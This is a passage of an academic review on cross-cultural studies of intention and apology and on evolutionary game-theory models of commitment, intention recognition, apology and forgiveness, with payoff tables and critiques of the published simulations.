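Finally, the village may want compensation regardless of what the man believed. Under strict liability, a person is held responsible for a harm even if they neither intended nor foresaw it. Barrett and Saxe cite a search of the same ethnographic archive that Curry and colleagues used, in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant records had some rule of this kind, typically for homicide. In the same search, 45 of 71 societies showed evidence of collective guilt, where a whole family or group is held responsible for what one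 member did. Both also exist in the United States, where the owner of a wild animal is liable for injuries it causes and a company can be liable for accidents that no employee could have foreseen. American law separates compensatory damages, which don't require bad intent, from punitive damages, which express outrage.

The clearest case of people ignoring intention for one wrong but not for others comes from Madagascar. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that Malagasy people believe incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community has to repair the damage. But if someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people distinguish sharply between an accident, which calls for an apology and restitution, and a deliberate act, which can lead to a village assembly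 and punitive damages.

Barrett and Saxe infer that the use of intention varies mainly between contexts within a society, and that no known society disregards mental states in every context. The Malagasy case supports the second claim, but their statistical argument for the first is weaker. They note that, in the ten-society data, societies differed about twice as much in how harshly they judged each wrong as in the weight they gave intention. But a society can judge theft harshly whether or not the thief made a mistake, so this comparison doesn't show whether context affects the weight of intention more than society does. In the same data, context and society mattered about equally. The weight of intention had a variance of 0.26 between societies and 0.25 between wrongs, and a further 0.23 came from particular societies treating intention differently for particular wrongs.

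### A closer look at Yasawa

In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues tested whether opacity norms explain the Yasawan results. They compared 151 Yasawans, who have such norms, with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 North Americans. Indo-Fijians, who descend from indentured labourers the British brought from India, live in the same country as the Yasawans and also put family and community first, but they have no opacity norm.

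Besides accidents, the stories included failed attempts, in which someone means harm but none occurs. Listeners who care more about intentions than outcomes should judge failed attempts more harshly than accidents, and those who care more about outcomes should do the reverse. On a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. North Americans rated failed attempts 0.50 points worse than accidents, and Indo-Fijians rated them 0.85 points worse, so a communal way of life alone does not explain the Yasawan pattern. Yasawans still gave intention some weight, since they judged deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidental harm.

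The stories stated what the character knew and wanted, but Yasawans did not entirely accept this. When they were asked whether the accidents had happened on purpose, their average answer was almost exactly midway between "on purpose" and "by accident", more than a point away from the other two groups. Some of their severity may therefore reflect doubt that the accidents were really accidents, as Rumsey's account of opacity would predict.

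In a further experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them, and then judged a story. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse, and nearly a full point more deserving of punishment, than those who had listed actions. The Canadians' judgements hardly differed between the two tasks. McNamara and colleagues conclude that opacity norms make thoughts less salient, and that a reminder makes them salient again. But the exercise also asked whether God could reward or punish people for their thoughts, so Yasawans who listed thoughts may have learned what the experimenter considered relevant. The experiment still counts against the view that people in societies with these norms never acquire the ability to use intentions in moral judgement, since a few minutes of listing would be unlikely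 to teach it.

### The parts of an apology

Linguists classify apologising as a speech act, which is something a person does by speaking, like promising. Lee and Park, in *Why Koreans Are More Likely to Favor "Apology*, use the linguist Elite Olshtain's definition, on which an apology supports a hearer whom a violation has offended or might offend. In the 1980s, Olshtain and Shoshana Blum-Kulka gave people unfinished dialogues, such as one in which a student has forgotten to return a professor's book, and divided the apologies that people wrote into five recurring parts:

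- an expression of regret ("I'm sorry")
- acceptance of responsibility ("I forgot your book")
- an explanation ("I left in a hurry")
- an offer of repair ("I'll bring it round tonight")
- a promise not to do it again

An apology needn't contain all five. Olshtain later found that speakers of Hebrew, Australian English, Canadian French and German chose among them in broadly similar ways. This is limited evidence of generality, because three of the four languages are European and the researchers had fixed the categories in advance. Still, the scheme shows that apology, which Pereira treats as one component, has separable parts. The offer of repair is the part that requires the person apologizing to give something up, and the promise resembles a commitment with no agreed penalty.

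People also apologise when nobody has done anything wrong. *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States* reports an experiment in which 152 people wrote an email asking for a favour. Japanese participants were more likely to include an apology, and Americans were more likely to include thanks. A count of apologies in the two countries would therefore include some that were not made to repair a wrong.

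### Whether apologising admits blame

Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, argue that an American who apologises accepts blame, while a Japanese person who apologises expresses general remorse and acknowledges that someone has suffered. They connect this difference with a tendency for Americans to attribute events to individuals and for Japanese people to attribute them to groups and situations.

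The first study was a survey of 38 American and 40 Japanese students, all women. The Japanese students recalled an average of 11 apologies in the past week and the Americans 4.5, but the answers varied so much that this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. On seven-point scales, the Japanese students were more willing to apologise for something a co-worker had done (4.2 against 3.4), and the Americans agreed more that apologising means admitting guilt (4.8 against 4.1). Since 4 was the neutral point, the Japanese students did not reject the link between apology and guilt, and the Americans endorsed it only mildly. The Japanese students also said they were more willing to take the blame when they weren't responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blame matters less to them.

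In a second study, about 100 students in each country watched a job interview with an accountant who had filed a false tax return. Some heard that she had not known the rules, and others that she had done it deliberately. In every version she admitted responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again. When the offence was deliberate, Japanese students were more willing than American students to rely on her (by about 0.8 standard deviations) and to give her responsibility. When it was an honest mistake, the two groups did not differ significantly.

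Maddux and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how well apologies repair trust. But every participant saw the accountant apologise, so the study can't separate the effect of the apology from attitudes to deliberate tax offences, which may differ between the countries. Dubbing the videos into Japanese may also have affected the results, since 17 of the 23 participants who misidentified the type of offence were Japanese.

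*The Implications of Apology* (1986), a legal comparison of Japan and the United States, is consistent with the survey. It describes differences between the two countries in what people consider a sincere apology and in the role of apologies in settling legal disputes. Keeping quiet can be prudent even for someone who feels remorse if a court may treat "sorry" as an admission.

### Costly apologies and reluctance to apologise

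The finding closest to Pereira's models concerns costly apologies, meaning those that require a sacrifice. Suppose a friend lets you down by accident and then cancels an important meeting to come and apologise. Someone who cared little about the friendship would be unlikely to do that, so the sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. In *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012) gave similar stories to people in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. In all seven countries, participants considered the costly apology more sincere than one that required no sacrifice. The same was true among Buddhists, Christians and Muslims.

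Agreement across seven countries on four continents is good evidence, although the participants were students. Cancelling a meeting gives the victim nothing, so the result also suggests that a cost can matter even when it isn't compensation. But a sincere apology does not always bring forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, found that cost affected both perceived sincerity and forgiveness, but affected sincerity more. Both fell as the wrong looked more deliberate, so the effect of an apology depends partly on the intention the victim infers.

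Willingness to apologise might still vary greatly. In honour cultures, a person's standing depends heavily on a reputation for strength, and an apology can look weak. Kirchner-Häusler, Uskul and colleagues, in *Assessing the Role of Honor Culture and Image Concerns in Impeding Apologies*, surveyed 5,471 adults in 14 societies around the Mediterranean, in East Asia and in the English-speaking West. They treated the men and women of each society as separate groups, 28 in all. Groups that put more weight on honour worried more about how apologising, rather than not apologising, would affect their reputation (correlation of 0.76 with perceived honour norms). Yet they were not significantly more reluctant to apologise (0.22). With 28 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so a modest link remains possible.

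In all 28 groups, people worried more on average about the damage to their image from failing to apologise than from apologising. This comparison is more reliable than a ranking of countries, because a national habit of choosing high or low numbers affects both answers. When Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues also asked participants to recall a time they had hurt someone, roughly three quarters said they had apologised. These are memories of real wrongs, whereas most of this research uses imaginary ones, but people may prefer to remember the times they behaved well.

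Different cultures may also share a pattern in who is owed an apology. *Cross-cultural differences in apology* reports that 376 participants in the United States, China and South Korea felt more obliged to apologise to a stranger than to a friend. But all these samples come from large modern states. There is no study of apology in small-scale societies comparable to the ten-population study of intention, only observations such as the Malagasy apology for a broken bucket.

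### Making up without words

Other primates repair relationships after fights without using speech. In the 1970s Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen watched chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo and saw former opponents seek each other out soon after a fight to kiss or embrace. Primatologists later added a control, in which they follow an animal for several minutes after a fight and again at a similar time on a day without one. If the two opponents make friendly contact sooner after the fight than on the other day, the observers count it as reconciliation. Many primate species reconcile by this test.

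Two experiments show that how readily macaques reconcile depends partly on their social experience, which makes the comparison with people more informative. Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer trained pairs of long-tailed macaques to feed side by side, so that neither could get the food alone. The pairs then reconciled after fights more often than before the training, as one would expect if reconciliation protects useful partnerships. De Waal and Denise Johanowicz housed young rhesus macaques, which seldom reconcile, with stump-tailed macaques, which often do. After five months the rhesus macaques reconciled much more often, and they continued to do so after the two species were separated.

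These macaques can forgive by Pereira's definition, which requires only that cooperation resumes. But they don't apologise, because making contact doesn't involve admitting fault and either opponent may start it. Repair after a conflict is thus more plausibly general than apology, and apology is more plausibly general than the admission of blame that English speakers often take the word to include. A simulated agent that confesses a defection and makes amends follows one local version of apology. In a Malagasy village, by contrast, the relatives of an incestuous couple may take part in the repair without having done anything wrong.

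## Mathematical models of commitment and intention recognition

Evolutionary models address questions that surveys and vignettes can't settle, namely whether keeping promises or recognizing intentions benefits those who do it, and whether such a practice would spread. The simplest of these models concerns commitment.

### A contract before a single round

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models two players who meet for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The model leaves out repetition, reputation and kinship, any of which can sustain cooperation without a contract. Before the round, a player may propose that both commit to cooperating. Arranging the deal costs the proposer ε, such as a lawyer's fee. A player who accepts the deal and then defects pays the proposer compensation δ. If the other player refuses, the two don't play and both get nothing.

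The population contains five strategies:

- A **proposer** offers a deal and cooperates if the other player accepts.
- An **unconditional cooperator** accepts any deal and always cooperates, but never proposes one.
- A **defector** refuses every deal and always defects.
- A **fake committer** accepts the deal and defects anyway.
- A **free-rider** accepts and honours a deal that somebody else pays for, but defects if nobody proposes one.

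When two proposers meet, only one of them pays the arrangement cost ε, so each pays ε/2 on average. The table shows the row player's payoff against the column player, using the payoffs from the first section (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1) and ε = 0.1.

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | R − ε/2 = 0.95 | R − ε = 0.9 | 0 | S + δ − ε = δ − 1.1 | R − ε = 0.9 |
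| **Cooperator** | R = 1 | R = 1 | S = −1 | S = −1 | S = −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |
| **Fake committer** | T − δ = 2 − δ | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |
| **Free-rider** | R = 1 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |

Among proposers, who earn 0.95 with each other, a lone fake committer earns 2 − δ. It can't invade once the compensation exceeds 1.05.

Han and colleagues use a slightly stricter test called risk dominance. One strategy risk-dominates another if a single player using it is more likely to take over a population of the other than the reverse. In a large population this holds when the strategy earns more in a half-and-half mix of the two. Against fake committers, proposers pass if 0.95 + (δ − 1.1) is greater than (2 − δ) + 0, which requires δ above 1.075. Against free-riders they pass if 0.95 + 0.9 is greater than 1 + 0, which is true here and stays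 true until ε reaches two thirds. More generally, if cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, proposers risk-dominate all three kinds of defector when

ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

In simulations with 100 players and a compensation (δ) of 4, the population consisted entirely of proposers most of the time, as long as the cost of arranging a deal was low. Raising δ beyond a threshold made almost no difference. Pereira and colleagues later described a "sweet spot" for penalties, above which cooperators become unwilling to pay for commitments. The 2013 payoffs don't produce that effect, because players pay δ only when they default, so a higher δ never hurts an honest player. The effect could appear if honest players sometimes defaulted by mistake, or if contracts with harsher penalties cost more to arrange.

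Someone also has to collect the compensation. If a fake committer avoids paying half the time, the expected compensation is δ/2, so the agreed sum has to exceed 2.15 instead of 1.075. Han and colleagues include this adjustment but don't model the collector. A court or a council of elders is a cooperative arrangement that somebody has to pay for, so the model explains cooperation between two people partly by assuming that the people around them already cooperate.

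### The free-rider on arrangement costs

No amount of compensation deters free-riders, because they never break a deal. A free-rider earns 1 against a proposer, while proposers earn 0.95 with each other, so free-riders spread in a population of proposers. But free-riders defect on one another and earn 0. If a share x of the population are proposers and the rest are free-riders, proposers earn 0.9 + 0.05x on average and free-riders earn x. These payoffs are equal when x is about 0.947, so the population should settle at roughly 95% proposers and 5% free-riders.

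That is a mild form of exploitation, since two free-riders meet in fewer than 0.3% of pairs and all other pairs cooperate. The free-riders also help by keeping out unconditional cooperators. In a population of only proposers, a cooperator earns 1 and spreads, which then gives defectors somebody to exploit. Han and colleagues saw their simulated populations cycle in this way. In the mixed population, a cooperator earns about 0.895, because it occasionally meets a free-rider without a contract, while everybody else earns 0.947.

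Higher arrangement costs make free-riding more serious. At a cost of 0.5, only two thirds of the population are proposers. At a cost of two thirds, the limit for risk dominance, only half are, and a quarter of all meetings end in mutual defection.

One remedy is for the proposer to insist on splitting the arrangement cost equally and to refuse to play otherwise. Proposers then risk-dominate the defectors and free-riders up to an arrangement cost of 2(b − c), which is 2 in the example, and the compensation only has to exceed c + ε/4. Near that limit, however, each partner's share of the cost is almost 1, which nearly cancels the gain of 1 from the agreement.

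*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, by Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, examined these mixed populations with 1,000 players. The 2013 analysis excluded stable mixtures by assuming that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. When the model allowed mixtures, proposers and free-riders coexisted at roughly the predicted shares.

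In another version of the model, the proposer had to pay before knowing whether the other player would accept. A person might hire the lawyer, or spend weeks courting a partner, and then be turned down. Removing the free-riders from this version let pure defectors take over. When proposers paid only after acceptance, removing the free-riders left a population of proposers, which cooperated slightly more than the mixed population had.

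The payoffs suggest why free-riders can be useful when proposers pay early. A lone proposer among defectors loses 0.1 at every meeting, so proposers can't spread. Free-riders among defectors earn 0, as the defectors do, so they can become more common by chance. Once they exceed a tenth of the population, a new proposer earns more than a defector, because it gains 0.9 from each meeting with a free-rider.

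In the repeated game, free-riders mostly lost their useful role. A proposer pays once for an agreement that covers many rounds, so the early payment matters less. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found no stable mixtures in this game, and cooperation usually did better without free-riders. Free-riders also helped defectors, particularly where players could apologise too cheaply for breaking a deal.

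*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* treats commitment as a preference, which can hold without a contract or court. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say 4, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who would accept any offer can expect to be offered nothing. If the proposer knows that she would rather reject an offer than take less than 2, he does best to offer 2. She gains from this preference, even though it would cost her money if he offered less. This works only if he knows about her preference, so this kind of commitment depends on others being able to recognise it.

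### Inferring an intention from past moves

Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, gave some players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a way to estimate whether a partner means to cooperate. The estimate uses both players' moves over the last M rounds. The partner's moves are direct evidence. Han, Pereira and Santos also include the estimating player's own moves, reasoning that a partner it has treated well has more cause to trust it and so to cooperate.

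The probability calculation reduces to a short rule. Let U be the number of times the recogniser cooperated minus the times it defected, and let V be the same balance for the partner. The recogniser cooperates if

sU + V ≥ 0.

The weight s equals 2h − 1, where h is the recogniser's estimate of the probability that a partner who fully trusts it intends to cooperate. One value used in the simulations, h = 0.6, gives s = 0.2.

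Suppose two recognisers with a memory of two rounds have been cooperating, and one defects by accident. The other has U = 2 and V = 0, which gives 0.4, so it keeps cooperating. The one that defected has U = 0 and V = 2, so it cooperates too. Two tit-for-tat players would have begun retaliating in turn. Against a player who always defects, the recogniser cooperates once, gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and defects from then on.

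Han and colleagues compared this strategy with tit-for-tat and with win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that went well and changes it otherwise. They tested each of the three separately in a population of 100 that also included unconditional cooperators and defectors. The table shows how much of the time everyone in the population used that strategy.

| Strategy | 1% errors, b/c = 2, weak selection | 10% errors, b/c = 3, strong selection |
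|---|---|---|
| Intention recognition | 68% | 91% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 10% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4% | 0% |

Under strong selection, where players rarely copy somebody who earns less, win-stay-lose-shift did badly because defectors exploited it. It did much better when tit-for-tat players were also present, though intention recognisers still did better. Longer memories also helped recognisers, since one mistake matters less in a record of ten rounds than in a record of two.

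This is a limited form of intention recognition, because the rule doesn't distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones and tolerates accidents only when a player's other moves outnumber them. Han and colleagues write that "intention" here means a player's general type, or how cooperative he tends to be. Participants in the ten-society study instead judged whether a man had taken a particular bag on purpose.

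A second model, from *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, comes closer to recognising a plan. Han, Pereira and Santos treat a player's intention as the strategy it is following. Their recogniser chooses among four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. To train it, they played every possible sequence of 5 to 10 moves against each strategy 20 times, with a 5% error rate, for a total of 40,320 games per strategy. They recorded how often each strategy made each move after each kind of round. For each strategy, the recogniser multiplies the frequencies that match the player's observed moves, then picks the strategy with the highest product.

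It identified the right candidate 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognised constant defectors 99.9% of the time, but win-stay-lose-shift only 58% of the time. After picking a candidate, it makes the move that earned the most against that candidate in training. It cooperates with tit-for-tat and defects against constant defectors and unconditional cooperators.

The intention recogniser's treatment of cooperators matters for any claim that intention recognition is a component of morality. In an error-free game of ten rounds, the recogniser cooperates twice with an unconditional cooperator and then defects eight times. It earns 18 and the cooperator loses 6, whereas mutual cooperation would have earned each of them 10. Han and colleagues attribute the strategy's success to "unshameful exploitation of unconditional cooperators". Two recognisers do cooperate with each other,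 in nine rounds out of ten, and in a mixed population with many defectors, recognisers won where defectors would otherwise have won. Intention recognition can therefore raise cooperation overall, but agents need it as much to exploit others as to cooperate with them.

The corpus model's results under noise are more mixed than the simple tally's. With 1% errors, recognisers beat all four other strategies, but with 5% errors they won only when selection was weak, and win-stay-lose-shift won when it was strong. Han and colleagues also deducted a cognitive cost from recognisers' payoffs for the effort of working out intentions. Recognisers survived small costs, but win-stay-lose-shift replaced them towards the top of the tested range of 0.00001 to 0.1. Mutual cooperation was worth 2 per round in those runs, so a fairly modest cost was enough to displace them. The claim in Pereira and colleagues'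 overview that agents who can recognise intentions "will prevail against those that cannot", even with extra cognitive costs, is therefore too strong for these results.

The recognisers also mostly met strategies they had trained on, whereas a person dealing with a stranger has no list of the strategies the stranger might use. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, acknowledges that neither model covers someone who changes their mind, since players in both keep one strategy for a whole generation.

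Han describes a model in which checking what a partner did reduces a player's payoff. Some players check every round until cooperation has lasted for a set number of rounds, and only occasionally after that. They can outcompete tit-for-tat players, who always check, when checking reduces the payoff by more than a negligible amount. Han interprets this reduced checking as trust, and expects people to rely on trust more with artificial agents, whose actions are harder to observe.

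### Choosing between a prediction and a contract

People often skip the contract when dealing with a relative or a firm they know well. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) models this in the one-round game. A player predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction if its confidence is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it pays for a contract. With a threshold of 0 the player never uses contracts, and with a threshold of 1 it always does.

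Suppose, to simplify, that you predict someone will cooperate, with probability y of being right. You gain 1 if they cooperate and lose 1 if they defect, so cooperating without a contract gives you y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average. If you propose a contract instead, anyone planning to defect refuses to sign, and you lose nothing. If signing lowers your payoff by 0.1, the contract gives you 0.9y on average, so going without one is better only if y exceeds about 0.91. If signing lowers your payoff by 0.5, going without is better once y exceeds two thirds.

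In the full model, an intermediate confidence threshold for trusting predictions usually did best. Players who trusted weak predictions lost out to defectors and free-riders, while those who demanded near-certainty lost payoff by arranging contracts they didn't need. Adding prediction to commitment helped most when commitment alone was failing because arranging deals took too much of the payoff or compensation was too low to deter fake committers. It helped less as predictions became less accurate, and free-riders took over when predictions were poor enough.

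The modellers assumed the accuracy of the predictions, setting it in proportion to confidence. Strangers in a single round have no shared history on which to base predictions. The result therefore shows how useful a given accuracy would be, but not whether people could achieve it. Faces, gossip or group membership might supply the information, but each can mislead.

### Agreements in groups

A proposer who meets a defector can leave, but the choice is harder for a group, because refusing to go ahead over one defector also deprives everyone who was willing to contribute. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues report that in earlier models, commitment proposers succeeded in groups as well as in pairs when the costs were suitable. The public goods game from the first section, in which four members have 10 coins each and the pot doubles, illustrates the group's choice.

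Suppose three members sign an agreement to contribute and the fourth refuses. If the signers go ahead anyway, they end with 15 coins each and the fourth member ends with 25, so copying higher earners favours refusing. If they cancel the project instead, all four keep their 10 coins. Refusing then brings no advantage, but each signer has 5 fewer coins than if the project had gone ahead.

The signers could instead go ahead and restrict the holdout's access to the proceeds. With complete exclusion, the signers share 60 coins and get 20 each, while the holdout keeps 10. This beats cancelling as long as exclusion costs each signer less than 10. Partial exclusion may not be enough, because if the holdout still gets half of a normal share, 7.5 coins, everybody ends with 17.5 before the signers have paid for the restriction. Whether exclusion is possible also depends on the good, since a village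 can lock a granary but can't keep one household from breathing cleaner air.

The group also has to decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose three of the four members have signed. If the project requires all four signatures, the fourth member gets 20 by signing and 10 by refusing. If three are enough, the fourth still gets 20 by signing but 25 by refusing. Requiring unanimity therefore gives the best incentive to sign, but it also lets one person stop the project. If a tenth of the population always refuses, a random group of four contains no refuser about 66% of the time, and a group of ten only about 35% of the time. This makes cancellation a worse policy in large groups, and restriction more attractive where it is feasible.

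Somebody also has to organise the agreement. If one member pays the 4 coins this costs, that member ends with 16 and the others with 20, which is the free-rider problem again. If a central body organises it and charges every signer 1 coin, they all end with 19, so nobody gains by waiting for someone else to organise. But members then pay for the body even when they would have cooperated without it.

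Models of punishment contain the same trade-off. Peer punishers each pay to punish a defector when they meet one, while pool punishers pay in advance into a common fund, much as taxpayers support a police force. Pool punishers can also punish members who contribute to the project but not to the fund. But Han and colleagues note that a population of pool punishers earns less on average than one of peer punishers, because the pool costs money even when there is nobody to punish.

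More recent work applies commitments to other settings. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) applies them to coordination, where the difficulty is choosing compatible actions, and Han's review reports that commitment strategies can succeed there too. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) considers public goods games in which location determines who plays with whom and an institution provides the incentives. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) applies institutional incentives to coordination.

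### Agreeing beforehand or punishing afterwards

Punishment without a prior agreement can also sustain cooperation, and Han and colleagues compared it with commitment in the one-round game. When each cost about 0.05, punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 on each defector, seven times the most anyone can gain by defecting, to match the level of cooperation that commitment produced. At higher costs punishment did better, because free-riders outcompeted the commitment proposers, whereas punishers also punish free-riders who defect.

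Part of commitment's advantage comes from being able to refuse to play. A proposer who meets a defector declines to play and gets 0. A punisher has to play, loses 1 to the defector, and then loses more by punishing. Isolating the effect of the agreement itself would require comparing proposers with punishers who can also refuse a partner. Without that comparison, the 2021 overview's claim that agreements work better than "just punishing afterwards" holds for agreements that take little payoff to arrange and for punishers who can't choose their partners.

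Another weakness of punishment is that anyone can punish anyone. Antisocial punishment, which targets cooperators or people who punish defectors, can spread in evolutionary models and undermine cooperation. Han and colleagues argue that commitment avoids this because only those who agreed to a deal can be penalised for breaking it. This is true by construction in their model, where compensation always goes from the party who defaulted to the party who didn't. Outside the model, a dishonest partner might sign a contract in order to accuse the other side of breaching it. Consent also protects people less when they have more to lose by refusing. A player who declines a deal in the model misses only the chance to play, whereas a tenant who declines a landlord's terms could lose their home.

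Han's review illustrates the usefulness of consent with a model of companies racing to develop artificial intelligence. Each company either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster. Under some conditions skipping them is better for everyone overall, but under others it is harmful and still wins the race. Penalising every company that skips precautions reduces the harm but also suppresses beneficial risk-taking. Penalising only those that had voluntarily promised to be safe reduces the harm without that side effect.

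### What the simulations prove

These results show that commitment and intention recognition can spread under the specified payoffs and against the specified rival strategies. Han and colleagues go slightly further, suggesting that natural selection may have shaped the human capacity for commitment. Pereira and colleagues later wrote that they had shown that the capacity "may have evolved through natural selection". Both statements are hedged and are fair as claims about what is possible, but there is little evidence for them as accounts of what happened. The models contain no information about how burdensome agreements were for early humans, how often cheats escaped, or which other strategies were present.

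The copying rule in the simulations can represent either inheritance or imitation, so the results don't single out natural selection. A population that adopted contracts by imitating a prosperous neighbour would fit the model just as well, and would need no evolved capacity specific to commitment.

The choice of rival strategies also matters. How well tit-for-tat does depends on the error rate, and how well win-stay-lose-shift does depends on which other strategies are in the population. Han, Pereira and Santos don't claim that the repeated prisoner's dilemma is necessarily a good model of how human cooperation evolved, and they find it hard to see intention recognition as the key cognitive skill behind it.

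A defender can reply that this sensitivity is useful, because changing an assumption shows which facts about the world matter. For example, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues modelled payment both before and after acceptance, and found that the timing determined whether free-riders protected cooperation or merely benefited from it, which a model with only one timing would not have shown. They conclude that making agreements easy to set up is crucial.

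The reply is right about what the models are good for, and it also yields predictions. Contracts should be rarer between people who can predict each other well. People should insist more often on sharing the cost of arranging an agreement when that cost is high. Where enforcement is weak, agreed penalties should be larger or agreements fewer. Anthropologists or economic historians could check these predictions against records of actual agreements. If the predictions held across many societies, that would be some evidence that the costs and benefits in the models resemble those people face, although people might also have arrived at the same arrangements by reasoning about them.

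## Mathematical models of apology, forgiveness and guilt

A contract that ends at the first defection works badly between people who make mistakes. Suppose two players would cooperate for ten rounds on average, but each defects by accident in 5% of rounds. If the first accident ends their agreement, it lasts only about five rounds, or fewer than four if each defects by accident in 10% of rounds. Retaliation without a contract is no better. Tit-for-tat players get stuck in alternating reprisals, and if both players use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects, one accidental defection ends their cooperation permanently.

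An offender can try to make up for a mistake by cooperating while the victim retaliates. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues consider this an inefficient way to apologise, since it may not settle the conflict. They propose an explicit apology instead, in which the offender pays the victim before the next round and the victim continues to cooperate.

In *The evolution of punishment and apology* (2000), Okamoto and Matsumura presented an early model of apology, motivated partly by the behaviour of other primates. Rhesus macaques that find food and keep quiet suffer more aggression from latecomers than those that call, and reconciliation after fights resembles apology. Both punishing and apologising look costly, especially for a subordinate animal that risks another attack, so their evolution needs explaining. According to Han and colleagues, an apology works only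 if it is costly enough, both in this model and in later ones from economics.

### What an apology has to cost

A simplified example, not taken from any of the published models, shows why. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 4, so two honest players each earn 3 per round. A cheat defects every round, apologises, and pays the partner an amount g. If the partner always forgives, the cheat earns 4 − g, which is 3.5 when g = 0.5 and 2.5 when g = 1.5. The cheat earns less than an honest player once g exceeds 1. This threshold equals the cost of cooperating because that cost is all the cheat saves by defecting.

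A payment g just above 1 deters cheats but doesn't fully compensate the victim. The victim gives up 1 to cooperate and receives g, so at g = 1.5 it ends the round with 0.5 instead of 3. Full compensation would take a payment of 4.

Honest players can accept fairly large apology payments, because over time the payments between two of them roughly cancel. But a player who has defected by mistake will apologise only if the relationship is worth more than the payment. If the partner will otherwise defect for good, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, nine more rounds are expected. These are worth 27, so apologising is worthwhile for any payment below 27. If the chance is 50%, the remaining rounds are worth only 3. At 25% they are worth 1, no more than the payment needed to deter a cheat. When the chance is lower still, no payment both deters cheats and is worthwhile for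 an honest player.

### Apologies with and without a contract

In their 2013 model, Han and colleagues combined a contract and an apology in one strategy. Before the first round, the player proposes a lasting agreement to cooperate. The player then always tries to cooperate, and pays its partner 2 whenever it defects by accident. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so the payment leaves the victim as well off as if the accident hadn't happened. A partner who defects without apologising owes a further penalty of 2.5, and the relationship ends.

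The simulations had 100 players, an average of ten rounds per pair and errors in 5% of moves. Arranging a contract took away 1 unit of payoff. Han and colleagues then removed the contracts and their penalties, and added a strategy that cooperates but never apologises for accidents. The table shows how much of the time the whole population used each strategy.

| Strategy | With contracts | Without contracts |
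|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, apologises for accidents | 75% | 23% |
| Accepts contracts, defects, never apologises | 6% | 48% |
| Refuses contracts, always defects | 10% | 18% |
| Defects every round, apologises every time | 5% | 8% |
| Cooperates unconditionally | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperates, never apologises for accidents | not included | 2% |

Apology on its own does little against a player who defects and walks away. The contract makes walking away expensive.

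How much the contract matters depends on how payoffs are scored. Han and colleagues use average payoffs per round, and their formula spreads a cheat's single gain over about two rounds instead of the expected ten. Without contracts, a cheat scores about 1.05 against an apologiser, slightly more than the 0.95 that each of two apologisers earns when paired. Over ten rounds, though, the two apologisers would each collect about 9.5 in total and the cheat only about 2. The averaging makes sense if a rejected cheat can quickly find somebody new to exploit, as in a large city or an online market. Where partners are scarce, apologisers should depend much less on contracts.

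Han and colleagues also report that players use costlier apologies inside committed relationships, because these help expose players who accept an agreement in bad faith. In tests, the combination of contract and apology outperformed tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift.

In their 2021 overview, Pereira and colleagues summarise the work on simulated populations as showing that apologies are uncommon between participants without commitments to one another. This seems to conflict with the three-country survey in which people felt more obliged to apologise to strangers than to friends, although an apology to a stranger may require very little sacrifice.

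### Revenge and forgiveness after a broken agreement

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) let players choose what to do after an agreement fails. Each strategy specifies whether the player proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, whether it cooperates during one, and how it behaves without one (always cooperating, always defecting, playing tit-for-tat or doing the opposite of tit-for-tat). In some versions, it can also stop playing. Arranging an agreement costs 0.25, and breaking one costs 4 in compensation. The other main settings match those of the 2013 model, except that the error rate varies.

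When players couldn't apologize, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and defected in every remaining round after a breach. They did better than players who left, and usually better than those who fell back on tit-for-tat. Populations of these vengeful players still cooperated more than populations that couldn't make agreements, reaching about 60% cooperation in the most cooperative version.

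Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then allowed an offender to keep the agreement alive by paying an amount γ. When players made errors in 10% of moves, the outcome depended on the price:

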